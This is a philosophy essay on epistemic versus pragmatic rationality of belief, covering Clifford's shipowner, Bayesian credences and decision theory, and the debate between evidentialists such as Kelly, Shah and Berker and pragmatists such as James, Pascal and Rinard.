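# Pragmatic and Epistemic Rationality in Belief: Buchak's Distinction and Its Use in Judging Speculative Research

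## Two ways to judge a belief

Philosophers judge beliefs by two standards. One is whether the believer's evidence supports the belief, and the other is whether holding it has good results. The two usually agree, since accurate beliefs tend to be useful. Sometimes they conflict, and philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about what a person should believe when that happens.

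The standard example comes from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old, not especially well built, and had often needed repairs. He had begun to doubt whether she was fit to sail, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talked himself out of his doubts. He told himself that she had come home safely from many voyages, that Providence would hardly fail so many families, and that it was ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors. By the day she left, he sincerely believed she was sound. She sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

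One way to judge the shipowner's belief is by the evidence. The ship's record of safe voyages was some evidence that it would survive another, but his wish to think well of contractors was not, and he had to weigh the record against the ship's age, construction and repairs. Clifford concluded that the owner "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The other way is to judge the belief by its results. It gave the owner peace of mind and spared him the cost of a refit, but it also contributed to the drowning of everyone on board, so the verdict depends on whose interests one counts.

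Clifford then supposed that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many others safely. He thought the owner would be just as guilty, because he would have had no better grounds for his belief. Judged by its results, though, the same poorly supported belief would be a good one, because the emigrants would arrive safely and the owner would save the money a more scrupulous owner would have spent on an unnecessary refit.

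One might reply that the owner's fault lay in what he did, not in what he believed, since he could have been certain of his ship and still had her examined before trusting lives to her. Clifford accepted this but thought it incomplete, for two reasons. Someone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate the question as fairly as someone in real doubt. And a belief that prompts no action today still shapes what the person believes and does later. Both claims are plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion than Clifford drew. They show that belief and action are hard to separate in practice, but not that a fault in one is always a fault in the other.

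### Belief, credence and evidence

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean taking something to be the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing something doesn't require actively reflecting on it or imply any uncertainty, as when people believe that they have heads. Someone who believes a claim is also typically disposed to act as if it were true, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

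On this picture, a person either believes a claim or does not. Many philosophers also use credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Lara Buchak explains the idea with bets in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*. Buchak believes both that the sun will rise tomorrow and that the day will be cloudless. But Buchak would pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the sun rises, and would not pay that much for the same bet on a cloudless day. Both are beliefs, but Buchak's credence in the sunrise is higher. Philosophers disagree about how high a credence must be to count as belief, and about whether belief is a matter of credence at all.

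Rational credences follow the rules of probability. No credence is negative, the credences in a full set of rival possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. So someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain should have credence 0.4 that it won't.

Evidence for a claim is whatever indicates that the claim is true. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) gives ordinary examples. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight has evidence that makes it fitting to believe there is something green in front of them. Nobody has evidence that the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. A piece of evidence supports a claim when learning it ought to raise one's credence in that claim.

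The usual rule for how far to raise it is conditionalization. Buchak gives a convenient example in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012). A woman is about to turn on the weather channel. Her credence that the forecaster will predict rain is 0.65. If he does, she thinks she ought to raise her credence in rain to 0.9; if he does not, she ought to lower it to 0.05. Those numbers fix her credence in every combination of forecast and weather:

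| Possibility | Before the forecast | After "rain" | After "no rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He predicts rain, and it rains | 0.585 | 0.9 | 0 |
| He predicts rain, and it stays dry | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0 |
| He predicts no rain, and it rains | 0.0175 | 0 | 0.05 |
| He predicts no rain, and it stays dry | 0.3325 | 0 | 0.95 |

If he predicts rain, she assigns probability zero to the two possibilities in which he predicts no rain, then divides the probabilities of the other two by 0.65 so that they add up to 1. Of those two, the one with rain is still nine times as likely as the one with dry weather. The rule never changes the ratio between the probabilities of possibilities that the new evidence fits equally well.

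Her credence in rain before the forecast is the sum of the two rainy rows, 0.6025, or about 0.6. It is also the average of 0.9 and 0.05, weighted by how likely she thinks each forecast is. She therefore cannot expect watching the forecast to raise or lower her credence on average. If she did, she should have changed her credence already.

### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality is believing what one's evidence strongly supports and refraining from believing what it makes improbable. This is Thomas Kelly's 2003 definition, which the paper *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) quotes. Pragmatic rationality is taking good means to one's ends, whatever those ends are.

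Writers also call epistemic rationality "evidential" or "theoretical" rationality, and Buchak sometimes writes of "truth-directed" reasons for belief. For pragmatic rationality, writers also use "practical", "instrumental" or "prudential", and Buchak generally prefers the first two. A moral reason to hold a belief, such as a duty to think well of a friend, belongs to a further standard, but like a pragmatic reason, it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

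Philosophers dispute whether epistemic and pragmatic rationality are two distinct kinds. W. V. Quine described the theory of how people ought to form beliefs as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". On that view, a person believes on good evidence because it is an efficient way to reach the truth, so epistemic rationality is pragmatic rationality with truth as its goal. Kelly rejects this. The disagreement matters because, if Quine is right, a person who did not care about the truth of some matter would seem to have no reason to follow the evidence about it.

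Decision theory gives a precise form to pragmatic rationality, as probability theory does to epistemic rationality. Decision theorists assign each possible outcome of an act a number, its utility, which measures how much the person values that outcome. The expected utility of the act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is. On the standard view, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

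Take the woman with the forecast again, and Buchak's values for getting wet (−3) and staying dry without an umbrella (2). With credence 0.6 in rain, going out without an umbrella has an expected utility of

0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 2 = −1.

Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 0 to her, whether or not it rains. Then she should take it. If the forecaster predicts no rain, her credence in rain falls to 0.05. Going without the umbrella then has an expected utility of 1.75, so she should leave it at home.

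A person's choices between gambles can fix the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that would be exactly as good to them as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. As with a temperature scale, one may choose the zero point and the size of the unit freely.

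In the umbrella case, how much the woman hates getting wet should affect whether she carries an umbrella, but not her credence in rain. Buchak's general rule is that one may not adopt a high credence in something for moral reasons or because one wants it to be true. Buchak applies this rule only to credences, and allows that all-or-nothing belief might properly respond to considerations other than evidence.

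The two kinds of rationality are harder to separate than the umbrella example suggests, even when it comes to the rules of probability. A well-known argument for those rules is that someone who breaks them can be sold bets that are certain to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If she buys bets at prices that match her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she is certain to lose $5. If this argument works, it gives a pragmatic reason for an epistemic rule. Philosophers who want an epistemic reason argue instead that for any set of credences that breaks the rules, another set is closer to the truth however things turn out, so someone who cares only about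 truth has enough reason to follow them.

### What caused it, what supports it, what follows from it

We can ask separately what caused a person's belief, what supports it, and what follows from their holding it. The shipowner believed his ship was sound because he wanted to avoid expense and deliberately tried to stifle his doubts. The ship's record of safe voyages supported his belief, but her age and condition counted against it. As a result of his belief, she sailed, the emigrants drowned and the insurers paid. A passenger might hold the same belief because a competent shipwright inspected the ship and reported that she was sound. The passenger's belief has a different cause and different support, and its consequences also differ because the passenger does not decide whether the ship sails.

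### Consistent and reasonable

A person can meet the formal rules and still believe something absurd, which Buchak raises as a worry about the definitions above. Suppose a man is confident that aliens have abducted him, and thinks his evidence supports this to exactly the degree that he believes it. His credences violate neither the rules of probability nor conditionalization.

More ordinary cases raise the same problem. A researcher sees a hundred ravens, all black. The probability rules and conditionalization do not settle whether she should become more confident that the next one will be black, though almost everyone would say she should. The answer depends on the credences she had before she saw the ravens, and some sets of starting credences satisfy every rule and still make her less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting credences that are consistent. Objective Bayesians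 add further requirements, for instance that she spread her credence evenly over certain possibilities unless she has a reason not to.

Pragmatic rationality has its own version of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and intends to press it. His intention fits his desire and his knowledge, but that doesn't settle whether he has any reason to press the button.

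Buchak therefore separates two senses of "rational". Rationality as consistency rules out certain combinations of beliefs, or of beliefs and preferences, whatever they are about. Reasonableness rules out particular beliefs or desires because of their content, whatever else the person thinks. Buchak's arguments are about consistency, so they concern what a person should do given their existing credences and values, not whether those credences and values are sensible. In a footnote to *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*, Buchak does hold that credences must track the evidence as well as agree with one another, but keeps that issue apart from what is rational given one's credences.

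This limits what the arguments can prove. If Buchak shows that a certain way of acting on a belief can be rational, the man with the alien story may be acting rationally too, as long as his credences and preferences have the right pattern. Anyone who objects to him would then have to object to his credences.

Philosophers have taken three main positions on how evidence and results bear on belief. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can justify a belief. Thomas Kelly, in *Varieties of Evidentialism* (2025), distinguishes three ideas that go by the name "evidentialism", and the relevant one here is the denial of pragmatism. Pragmatists about belief hold that the good or harm a belief does can help to justify it, as William James argued against Clifford in 1896. Others, including Buchak, hold that there are two separate standards, each sound in its own domain and neither reducible to the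 other. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that people's epistemic and practical goals can conflict even when no comforting falsehood is involved, because of the nature of rational action itself.

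## The view that only evidence can justify a belief

Clifford told the story of the shipowner to introduce the general rule that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He meant the rule to cover trivial beliefs as well as important ones, and he did not excuse people who were too busy to study a question properly. Such a person, he wrote, "should have no time to believe."

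The rule is less paralysing than it sounds because it governs belief, not action. Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, since acting and seeing what happens is how they get the evidence that may justify belief later. A doctor can prescribe a drug that will probably help, but she must not believe that it will help until her evidence is good enough.

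Clifford defended the rule by describing how careless belief harms both the believer and other people. A thief makes himself dishonest even if the owner never misses the money. In the same way, someone who holds an unsupported belief makes himself more credulous and a little worse at weighing evidence, even if the belief turns out to be true or never affects what anyone does. Someone who doesn't care whether his beliefs are true also encourages his neighbours to lie to him, and a society of such people would lose the habit of testing what it hears.

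All of these are consequences of belief, so a pragmatist could accept every one of Clifford's premises, and they support his rule only where believing does such harm. Suppose a woman with a week to live believes, on thin evidence, that her estranged brother has forgiven her, and tells nobody. Her habits of thought have little time to deteriorate, and the belief gives her considerable comfort. To condemn it, Clifford would have to say that the harm outweighs the comfort even here, and he offered no evidence for that.

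Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, thinks William James rebutted Clifford with cases in which a belief that goes beyond the evidence does no harm, or does some good. Moral evidentialism still has defenders, including Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*. But most recent evidentialists no longer base their case on harm. They argue that a benefit, however large, is the wrong sort of thing to justify a belief.

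### Evidence about things nobody wants to know

In 2003 Thomas Kelly attacked Quine's engineering view of epistemic rationality with the example of someone who plans to see a film and takes care not to find out how it ends. Suppose a friend blurts out the ending. The argument is then:

1. If epistemic rationality is taking good means to one's goals, a person has reason to believe what the evidence supports only when believing it would serve some goal of theirs.
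2. Believing the truth about the ending serves no goal of the filmgoer's, who would much rather not know.
3. Once the friend has spoken, the filmgoer still has reason to believe that the film ends that way.
4. So people can have reason to believe things when believing them serves none of their goals.
5. So epistemic rationality is not a matter of taking good means to one's goals.

An opponent could deny that the filmgoer has any reason to believe the ending, as the philosopher Adam Leite did in 2007. Leite distinguished what a person's evidence supports from what the person has reason to believe, and pointed out that forming an opinion on countless matters would be pointless, however good the evidence. Kelly answered that nobody can comfortably say "I have overwhelming evidence that this is true, but no reason to think that it is true". If Leite were right, that sentence should sound ordinary.

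Leite has a point about idle opinions, but evidentialists can accept it. They need only say that if someone takes a view about how the film ends, the evidence determines which view to take. That claim doesn't require people to form a belief about everything their evidence settles.

Peter Brössel, Anna-Maria Eder and Franz Huber look for a middle position in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*. They compare evidence to the financial reason for buying a lottery ticket when the ticket is worth more, on average, than it costs. That reason exists even for people who don't care about money, but it determines what someone should do only if they care about money. They say evidence likewise gives everyone a reason to believe *given the goal of having the truth*. Since nearly everyone has that goal nearly all the time, we forget the condition, and Kelly's sentence sounds absurd.

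As for the film, they suggest that the filmgoer does want the truth about the ending but prefers to get it in the most entertaining way, by watching. That explanation works for someone who plans to see the film, but not for someone who will never see it and overhears the ending on a bus. They have to fall back on the conditional reason in the second case.

Both sides agree that an epistemically rational belief is one the evidence supports. They disagree about whether someone who does not care whether a claim is true makes a mistake by ignoring the evidence for it. Brössel, Eder and Huber mention a grieving mother who wants to believe that her dead son was a good person, whether or not he was. On their account, the belief may be rational given what she wants, though not epistemically rational. On Kelly's account, the evidence still bears on what she should believe, whatever she wants. But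 even if Kelly is right, the comfort the belief gives the mother might be a second reason to hold it, alongside the evidence. Evidentialists need a different argument to rule that out.

### Asking whether to believe something

A person who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing immediately asks whether it is snowing, and looks out of the window. Shah calls this transparency. Supposing and imagining don't work like this, since anyone can suppose that it is snowing without checking the weather. Even some pragmatists accept the point. Richard Foley, whom Shah quotes, says that an offer of a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat might convince you that you had a good economic reason to believe it, but would not persuade you that the earth is flat.

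Shah combines transparency with a claim about what reasons are for:

1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe a claim only if it could be the reason *for which* they believe it.
2. It could be that only if it could move them towards the belief by serving as a premise when they consider whether to hold it.
3. When people consider whether to believe a claim, they can treat only its truth or falsity as relevant.
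4. The benefit of believing a claim has no bearing on whether the claim is true.
5. So the benefit cannot serve as a premise, and it is not a reason to believe the claim.

The first two steps express the idea that reasons guide people. Telling someone they have a reason to repay a loan is advice, and advice is pointless if the person could never act on it. As Shah puts it, we can sensibly say it would be wonderful if someone jumped over the moon, but not that they have a reason to.

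Foley accepts the psychology but rejects this idea about reasons. On his view, people's inability to respond directly to the benefits of a belief is an obstacle to believing what they have most reason to believe, like a phobia that keeps someone off a plane they have good reason to board.

Shah replies by asking why transparency holds. A desire for true beliefs doesn't explain it, because it holds even for people who would prefer a comforting falsehood. A husband may prefer not to know about his wife's affair, but when he asks himself whether to believe that she is faithful, he still ends up asking whether she is. Nor can the explanation be that only evidence causes human beliefs, since wishful thinking causes them too. Shah's explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to *believe* something,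 as opposed to whether to suppose it, has already adopted that standard. If so, no possible creature could have a non-evidential reason for belief.

The standard for belief is truth, but evidentialists say that evidence justifies belief, and evidence can support a false belief. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, imagines a farmer in Saskatchewan who credits his wheat to soil, climate and careful farming. In one field he is wrong, because aliens have been adjusting the plants molecule by molecule and leaving no trace. If truth alone settled what he ought to believe, he ought to believe that aliens are responsible. Shah avoids this result by treating reasons as *indications* of whether a belief is correct, and all the farmer's indications point to the soil.

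It is less clear whether a standard of correctness excludes every other kind of reason. A pianist plays the correct note when she plays the one in the score, but if she has been hired for a comedy sketch, she has a good reason to play wrong ones. Shah can reply that the pianist can decide to hit a wrong note for money, while nobody can decide to believe something for money. The argument then depends again on what people are able to do.

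### Getting oneself to believe

People sometimes come to hold a belief because it would benefit them. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence some probability, however small, should believe in God, because the prospect of eternal bliss gives believing a higher expected utility than not believing. He advised readers who accepted this argument but still couldn't believe to take holy water and have masses said until belief came naturally.

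Shah compares Pascal's advice to a pill that makes people believe in God. Someone might reason that the belief would be good for them and that the pill would produce it, so they should take the pill. This reasoning ends in a decision to take a pill, not in the belief that God exists. Shah concludes that what to believe and what belief to bring about are separate questions, and concedes that "the pragmatist would win hands down" on the second question.

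Kelly (2002) gives more everyday cases in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*. If somebody offers you money to believe that the lights are on in your office, you can go and switch them on. A parent who can't sleep for worry can phone to find out whether their child has arrived safely. In both cases the wish to have a belief leads to an action, the action produces evidence, and the belief rests on that evidence.

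Kelly tests what a belief is based on by asking what would make the person give it up. An agnostic accepts Pascal's argument, throws herself into religious life and in time becomes sincerely convinced that God exists. Then a despot who persecutes believers takes power. She knows her belief is now dangerous, but she doesn't stop believing. If the despot had arrived earlier, while she was still trying to convert, she would have stopped trying. So the expected benefit was the basis for her attempt to convert but not for her belief.

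It makes no difference that the benefit works only through intermediate steps. Parents can ensure that a child goes to a good university only by saving for years, and the child's good is still their reason for saving. Kelly holds that a belief's rationality depends on what it rests on, and that beliefs cannot rest on benefits, so benefits never make a belief rational. Kelly is less sure why beliefs cannot rest on benefits, but guesses that this is part of what makes something a belief and not an action. Kelly claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to the other side.

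Reisner thinks evidentialists still bear the burden of proof, because the difficulty of believing for a benefit does not show that the benefit is no reason to believe. The older evidentialist argument, which Reisner finds in Kelly among others, assumes that people have reason to believe only what they *can* believe, so it depends on what "can" means. If it means "can by deciding to", nobody has reason to believe anything, because people can't believe by decision even when the evidence is excellent. If it means "can, given their psychology at the moment", a dogmatist who is incapable of responding to the evidence has no reason to respond to it, which no evidentialist wants to say. If it means "physically can", the argument no longer rules out benefits as reasons, because hypnosis or a blow to the head could produce the belief.

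Kelly can answer the hypnosis case, since a belief planted by a hypnotist is not based on its benefits, but the dogmatist is harder to deal with. Shah's version counts only *unalterable* features of a person's psychology, which helps if every dogmatist could in principle stop being dogmatic. *A new argument for pragmatism?* turns the point against Shah, arguing that a pragmatist can satisfy the demand that reasons be able to guide deliberation and an evidentialist can't.

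People may sometimes reason from benefits to beliefs. Reisner describes a dying person who thinks obliteration is too terrible to contemplate and concludes that they will be reincarnated. People do reason like this, but Shah could reply that the dying person is misjudging the evidence, not setting it aside, because they rely on the bad principle that the world contains nothing so terrible. Kelly would add that wishful thinkers believe something because it would be good if it were *true*, whereas Pascal's argument is about what would be good to *believe*.

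These replies save the claim that people cannot reason from benefits to beliefs only by redescribing the people who seem to do so. Way, in *Two Arguments for Evidentialism*, argues that this claim is either false or no help to evidentialists. Evidentialists might do better to say that such reasoning is possible but bad. Reisner objects that they would then need a reason for calling it bad that doesn't already assume that only truth matters to belief. Piller (2016), in *Evidentialism, Transparency, and Commitments*, finds Shah's argument unconvincing but accepts its general outlook for other reasons.

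Reisner also offers a case against the claim that only evidence can justify a belief. In it, a machine reads your beliefs and will shortly display a number. If you believe some particular positive number will appear, it displays half of that number plus 1. If you believe zero or some negative number will appear, it displays half of that number minus 1. If you have no belief about the number, it displays 16. You built the machine, so you know how it works.

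If you believe 28, it shows 15. If you suspend judgment, you know that it will show 16, so you come to believe 16, and then it shows 9. Only 2 and −2 are correct when you believe them: half of 2, plus 1, is 2, and −2 works for the same kind of reason. You have no evidence in advance for either, because what appears depends on which you believe. Yet you would know that any other number was wrong, and that having no opinion was wrong too. Reisner concludes that you ought to believe one of the two without evidence for it.

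The example refutes the claim that *only evidence* can be a reason for belief, but it gives pragmatists very little support. The reason for the belief in 2 is that it would be true, and money and comfort play no part. Evidentialists can fall back on the weaker claim that only considerations connected with truth can justify a belief, which is all they need in the dispute with pragmatists.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

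For other attitudes, too, there are both reasons that bear on their object and reasons for being in the state. Suppose you meet a wild animal of a kind that kills people. That is a good reason to be afraid of it. If the animal is more likely to attack when it smells fear, you also have a reason to calm yourself, but that reason doesn't make the animal any less dangerous. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* against fear, because it concerns the effects of being afraid rather than the animal. The money for believing that the earth is flat is likewise the wrong kind of reason for believing it.

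Kelly, who gives the example of the animal, has a subtler one about regret. In it, he misses a chance to meet a famous person. He habitually wastes such chances because missing them never bothers him afterwards. A girlfriend who wants to cure the habit will try to make him regret this one by describing how much he missed. She won't explain how useful regret would be, because a person can't regret a missed meeting for the reason that regret would be useful.

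These examples help evidentialists by showing that the distinction was not invented to protect a theory of belief. The distinction doesn't apply to every attitude, however. Because preparing for an unlikely disaster can be worthwhile, planners may suppose that it will happen, and Kelly thinks this benefit is a perfectly good reason for supposing it.

Kelly thinks philosophers often overlook the distinction, for example in the betting argument for the rules of probability. Kelly objects that losing money is a bad result of having credences that break the rules, but doesn't show that the credences are irrational. A defender of the argument could answer that the certain loss matters only as a symptom of valuing the same bets in two inconsistent ways.

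The distinction is hard to state precisely. According to Reisner, Pamela Hieronymi proposed in 2005 that the right kind of reason for a belief bears on whether the claim is true, while the right kind of reason for an intention bears on whether to do the thing. Reisner objects that "bears on" cannot mean the same for beliefs and intentions. A reason that bears on whether it will rain is evidence that it will. If reasons for intending to boil a cabbage worked the same way, they would be evidence that one is going to boil it, and the intention would be a prediction. So "bears on" must mean something like "is relevant to how one ought to answer", and pragmatists deny that only truth is relevant to that.

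Reisner illustrates this objection with a person who is asked about a friend's expensive new painting, and who may have to consider the friend's feelings as well as the painting. The illustration is weaker than the objection, because the friend's feelings are a reason to *say* something kind but don't affect what the person should think of the painting.

Evidentialists can also support the distinction by looking at how reasons of each kind combine. *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* (Berker 2018) takes this approach. Suppose you have equally strong evidence that the number of books in Berker's office is odd and that it is even. You should have no opinion. But if Berker offers you $1,000 to believe that it is odd and $1,000 to believe that it is even, either belief would do, and having no opinion would be foolish because it earns nothing. Equally good reasons for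 two actions combine in the same way, since either action is fine. Berker argues that the obvious explanation is that the money is a reason for an action, namely getting yourself to believe something.

This is also a problem for anyone who wants to weigh evidence and benefits together. If the evidence and the offers are both evenly balanced, the evidence favours having no opinion, while the money is a reason to have one. Berker admits that someone could write a rule for combining them, but argues that any rule with sensible results would have been rigged to produce them. A pragmatist can escape this particular difficulty by denying that evidence is ever in itself a reason for belief, as Susanna Rinard does in *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), or by holding that the two kinds of reason never combine into one verdict. Berker extends the argument to both positions.

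### What evidentialists do not claim

Another idea that Kelly finds under the name "evidentialism" is Feldman and Conee's thesis that what a person is *epistemically* justified in believing depends on their evidence. Someone can hold this thesis and also think there are practical reasons for belief, as Berker notes Feldman does.

Evidentialists of either sort also do not say which questions people should investigate. Kelly imagines someone who always believes exactly what their evidence supports, but who wants their beliefs to be as pleasant as possible. This person looks for more evidence when what they have is unwelcome, hoping the balance will change, and stops looking when it is welcome. Each of their beliefs fits their evidence, but the beliefs as a whole are slanted towards comfort. Kelly notes that Robert Nozick seems to recommend something like this in philosophy, working hard to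 undermine arguments against free will but not equally strong arguments about less important matters.

Clifford thought that a man who avoids books and company that might raise doubts about his beliefs is living "one long sin against mankind". His rule therefore went beyond evidentialism, which concerns only what people should believe given the evidence they have. Whether they also have an epistemic duty to gather more is a separate dispute.

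That dispute can still raise a problem for evidentialism. Jane Friedman has suggested that rational inquirers often have to break the usual rules for belief. For instance, someone counting a tower's windows will lose count if she also forms every belief her evidence supports about the people walking past. In *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, McGrath defends Feldman and Conee against this objection by separating justification from obligation. On this view, the window counter's evidence justifies her in believing that a man in a red coat has just gone by, but she has no duty to stop counting and believe it.

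## The view that good consequences can justify a belief

William James agreed with Clifford about most beliefs. But in *The Will to Believe* (1896) he argued that on a few questions people may base their beliefs on their hopes and needs, and he set conditions for identifying those questions.

The choice has to be *live*, meaning the person could really come to believe either side. It has to be *forced*, with no way to avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because the person can stay at home. It has to be *momentous*, like the offer of a place on the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole, which would come only once and change the life of anyone who took it. Finally, evidence must be unable to settle the question.

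Religion was James's main example. An agnostic who waits for proof will not be wrong if there is no God. But if there is one, James thought, the agnostic misses the benefits of faith as surely as an atheist does, so waiting is also a risk. This choice may not be forced, however. People can pray, go to services and live much as believers do while remaining unsure, and if those practices bring the benefits, nobody has to believe to get them. James could answer that he largely meant readiness to act when he wrote about belief. That would bring him closer to Clifford, who allowed people to act on probabilities too weak for belief.

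James's other argument doesn't depend on religion. He pointed out that people who want knowledge have two separate aims, to gain truths and to avoid errors. A person could gain every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error by believing nothing. Clifford's rule gives most weight to avoiding error, and James compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James thought this preference came from Clifford's temperament. Evidence bears on how likely a claim is, but not on whether it is worse to miss a truth or to believe a falsehood.

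An evidentialist could accept nearly all of this, because the argument doesn't appeal to the comfort a belief might bring. It suggests that evidence alone doesn't determine how much evidence a belief requires, but it doesn't show that being happier is a reason to believe something.

James also thought that few scientific questions meet his conditions. A scientist seldom has to decide right away, so she loses little by waiting for more evidence.

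Pascal's wager drops the condition about evidence and makes the reward infinite, so the evidence matters only if it rules God out entirely. James thought the wager could persuade only people who already saw believing in masses and holy water as a live possibility.

### Treating belief like anything else

Susanna Rinard thinks there is no good reason for the condition about evidence. If the benefits of a belief are a reason to hold it when the evidence is balanced, they are still a reason when the evidence tips against it, though stronger reasons may outweigh them. *Against the New Evidentialists* gives the example of a patient with a dangerous illness who has about a 20% chance of recovery if she believes she will survive, and about 5% if she doesn't. Many people would advise her to believe it, even though her survival would remain improbable.

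Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, turns this thought into a general theory. Imagine a birthday present that contains a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. According to the book, people are happier if they spend time in nature, listen to music and believe in an afterlife. One button takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite CD, and the third makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. You want to enjoy your week off, so you press all three. Most people would say that it is rational to be in Costa Rica and to listen to the music, but not to hold the belief. Rinard's argument against treating the belief differently goes roughly like this:

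1. Some principle determines whether it is rational to be in a state such as wearing a raincoat or listening to music. Perhaps the state must have the highest expected value of those available.
2. Other things being equal, a theory that applies one principle to every state is better than a theory with a special principle for belief.
3. Belief does not differ from other states in any way that calls for a special principle.
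4. So the principle for raincoats and music is also the principle for belief.
5. If that principle is highest expected value, it is rational to hold a belief with the highest expected value, even when the evidence is against it.

Rinard calls the fourth step *Equal Treatment*. It doesn't commit anyone to maximizing expected value. Someone who thinks we should always act for the good of everyone could accept the first four steps and conclude that we should believe whatever would be best for everyone.

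The third step needs the most defence, since belief seems to have a special connection with truth. Rinard explains this connection by saying that true beliefs are useful. To get to a talk, you need to know when and where it is, and to buy a house, you need to know what a crack in the basement indicates. So in ordinary life, the evidence nearly always supports the beliefs that serve your goals. Rinard compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in key. Singing in key is normally a good policy, but not when a tyrant threatens to torture the singer unless he sings out of tune.

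People also seem to have less control over their beliefs than over their actions. Rinard replies that control depends on circumstances in both cases. A deaf person cannot choose to listen to a CD, and anyone with the three-button machine could choose to believe in an afterlife. Perhaps only states that people control can be rational or irrational. If so, most actual beliefs are neither, but the same would be true of a prisoner's listening to music when the guards control the speakers.

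Kelly and Shah would answer that benefits cannot guide belief as evidence does. Kelly's convert, for instance, went on believing in God after the belief had become dangerous. *Against the New Evidentialists* replies with an example about wool socks. You put them on for warmth and go snowshoeing, and after an hour your feet are too hot. You no longer have your reason for wearing wool, but you keep wearing it until you stop to take off the snowshoes and change. Kelly's test implies that warmth was never your reason for wearing the socks, which is absurd.

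Evidentialists could limit the test to states of mind, which can change without any physical action. Rinard answers with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you a fortune if, today, you intend to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow. You get the money whether or not you drink it. Since you know that you will have no reason to drink it when the time comes, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Rinard argues that if the test is right, the benefits of an intention are no more a reason for it than the benefits of a belief are a reason for the belief, and there are no pragmatic reasons of any sort.

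That last step goes too far. The money can't directly produce an intention to drink, but the merits of drinking something routinely do. Evidentialists can use Hieronymi's distinction to say that a reward for having a state of mind is the wrong kind of reason for an intention as well as for a belief. Singh, in *Evidentialism doesn't make an exception for belief*, uses this sort of idea against Rinard's appeal to simplicity. On Singh's account, the rationality of every attitude depends on the right kind of reasons for it, and the right kind of reasons for belief are evidence, so evidentialists also have a single principle for all attitudes.

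Simplicity does not favor either theory, because each applies a single standard to a different range of things. Rinard groups belief with raincoats and holidays, and Singh groups it with states such as fear. Other emotions do not settle the matter either, because the same dispute arises about them. Rinard suggests in *Equal Treatment for Belief* that someone might do better not to be angry about a real injustice if the anger would only provoke more injustice. Rinard, a former evidentialist, doubts that any argument would convert a committed evidentialist, and thinks the change of view is more like suddenly seeing a picture differently.

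### The demon and the false sum

In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip describe a case on which the positions disagree. You have good reason to think that a powerful demon will torment your relatives for ever if you don't come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and nothing you know supports that sum.

Nearly everyone agrees that if you have a pill that would produce the belief, you should take it. They disagree about the belief itself:

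- Evidentialists say that you should not believe it. The threat is a reason to *get yourself* to believe it, and that is a reason for an action.
- Rinard says that you should believe it, full stop. In answer to a similar case about contradictions, Rinard accepts that it could be rational to believe one, and asks who would sooner avoid a contradiction than give everyone a life of bliss.
- Some pragmatists think that evidence and benefits are both reasons for belief and can be weighed against each other. They would say that the torture easily outweighs the arithmetic.
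- Others think that the two kinds of reason are real but cannot be combined. By one standard you should believe it and by the other you should not, and there is no overall answer.

Pragmatists have to weigh the harm of a false belief against the reward for holding it. In *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief and the wrong kind of reasons problem*, Reisner (2008) imagines a millionaire who will give you half his fortune if you believe that the tomb of Augustus is in Stockholm, when you have just seen it in Rome. That mistake would hardly affect your life. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would cause trouble every time you counted anything, but it would still be less bad than an eternity of torture, if that were the alternative.

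Evidentialists advise taking the pill but not holding the belief. Rinard objects that nobody can follow this advice, because the pill causes the belief. If you should take the pill and should not have the belief, it seems that you should do both, which is impossible. Evidentialists could deny that two separate duties add up to a duty to do both. Someone who has promised Anna to go to a party and promised Lisa to stay away may have two duties that cannot both be fulfilled. Rinard thinks that such a person should simply break whichever promise it is better to break.

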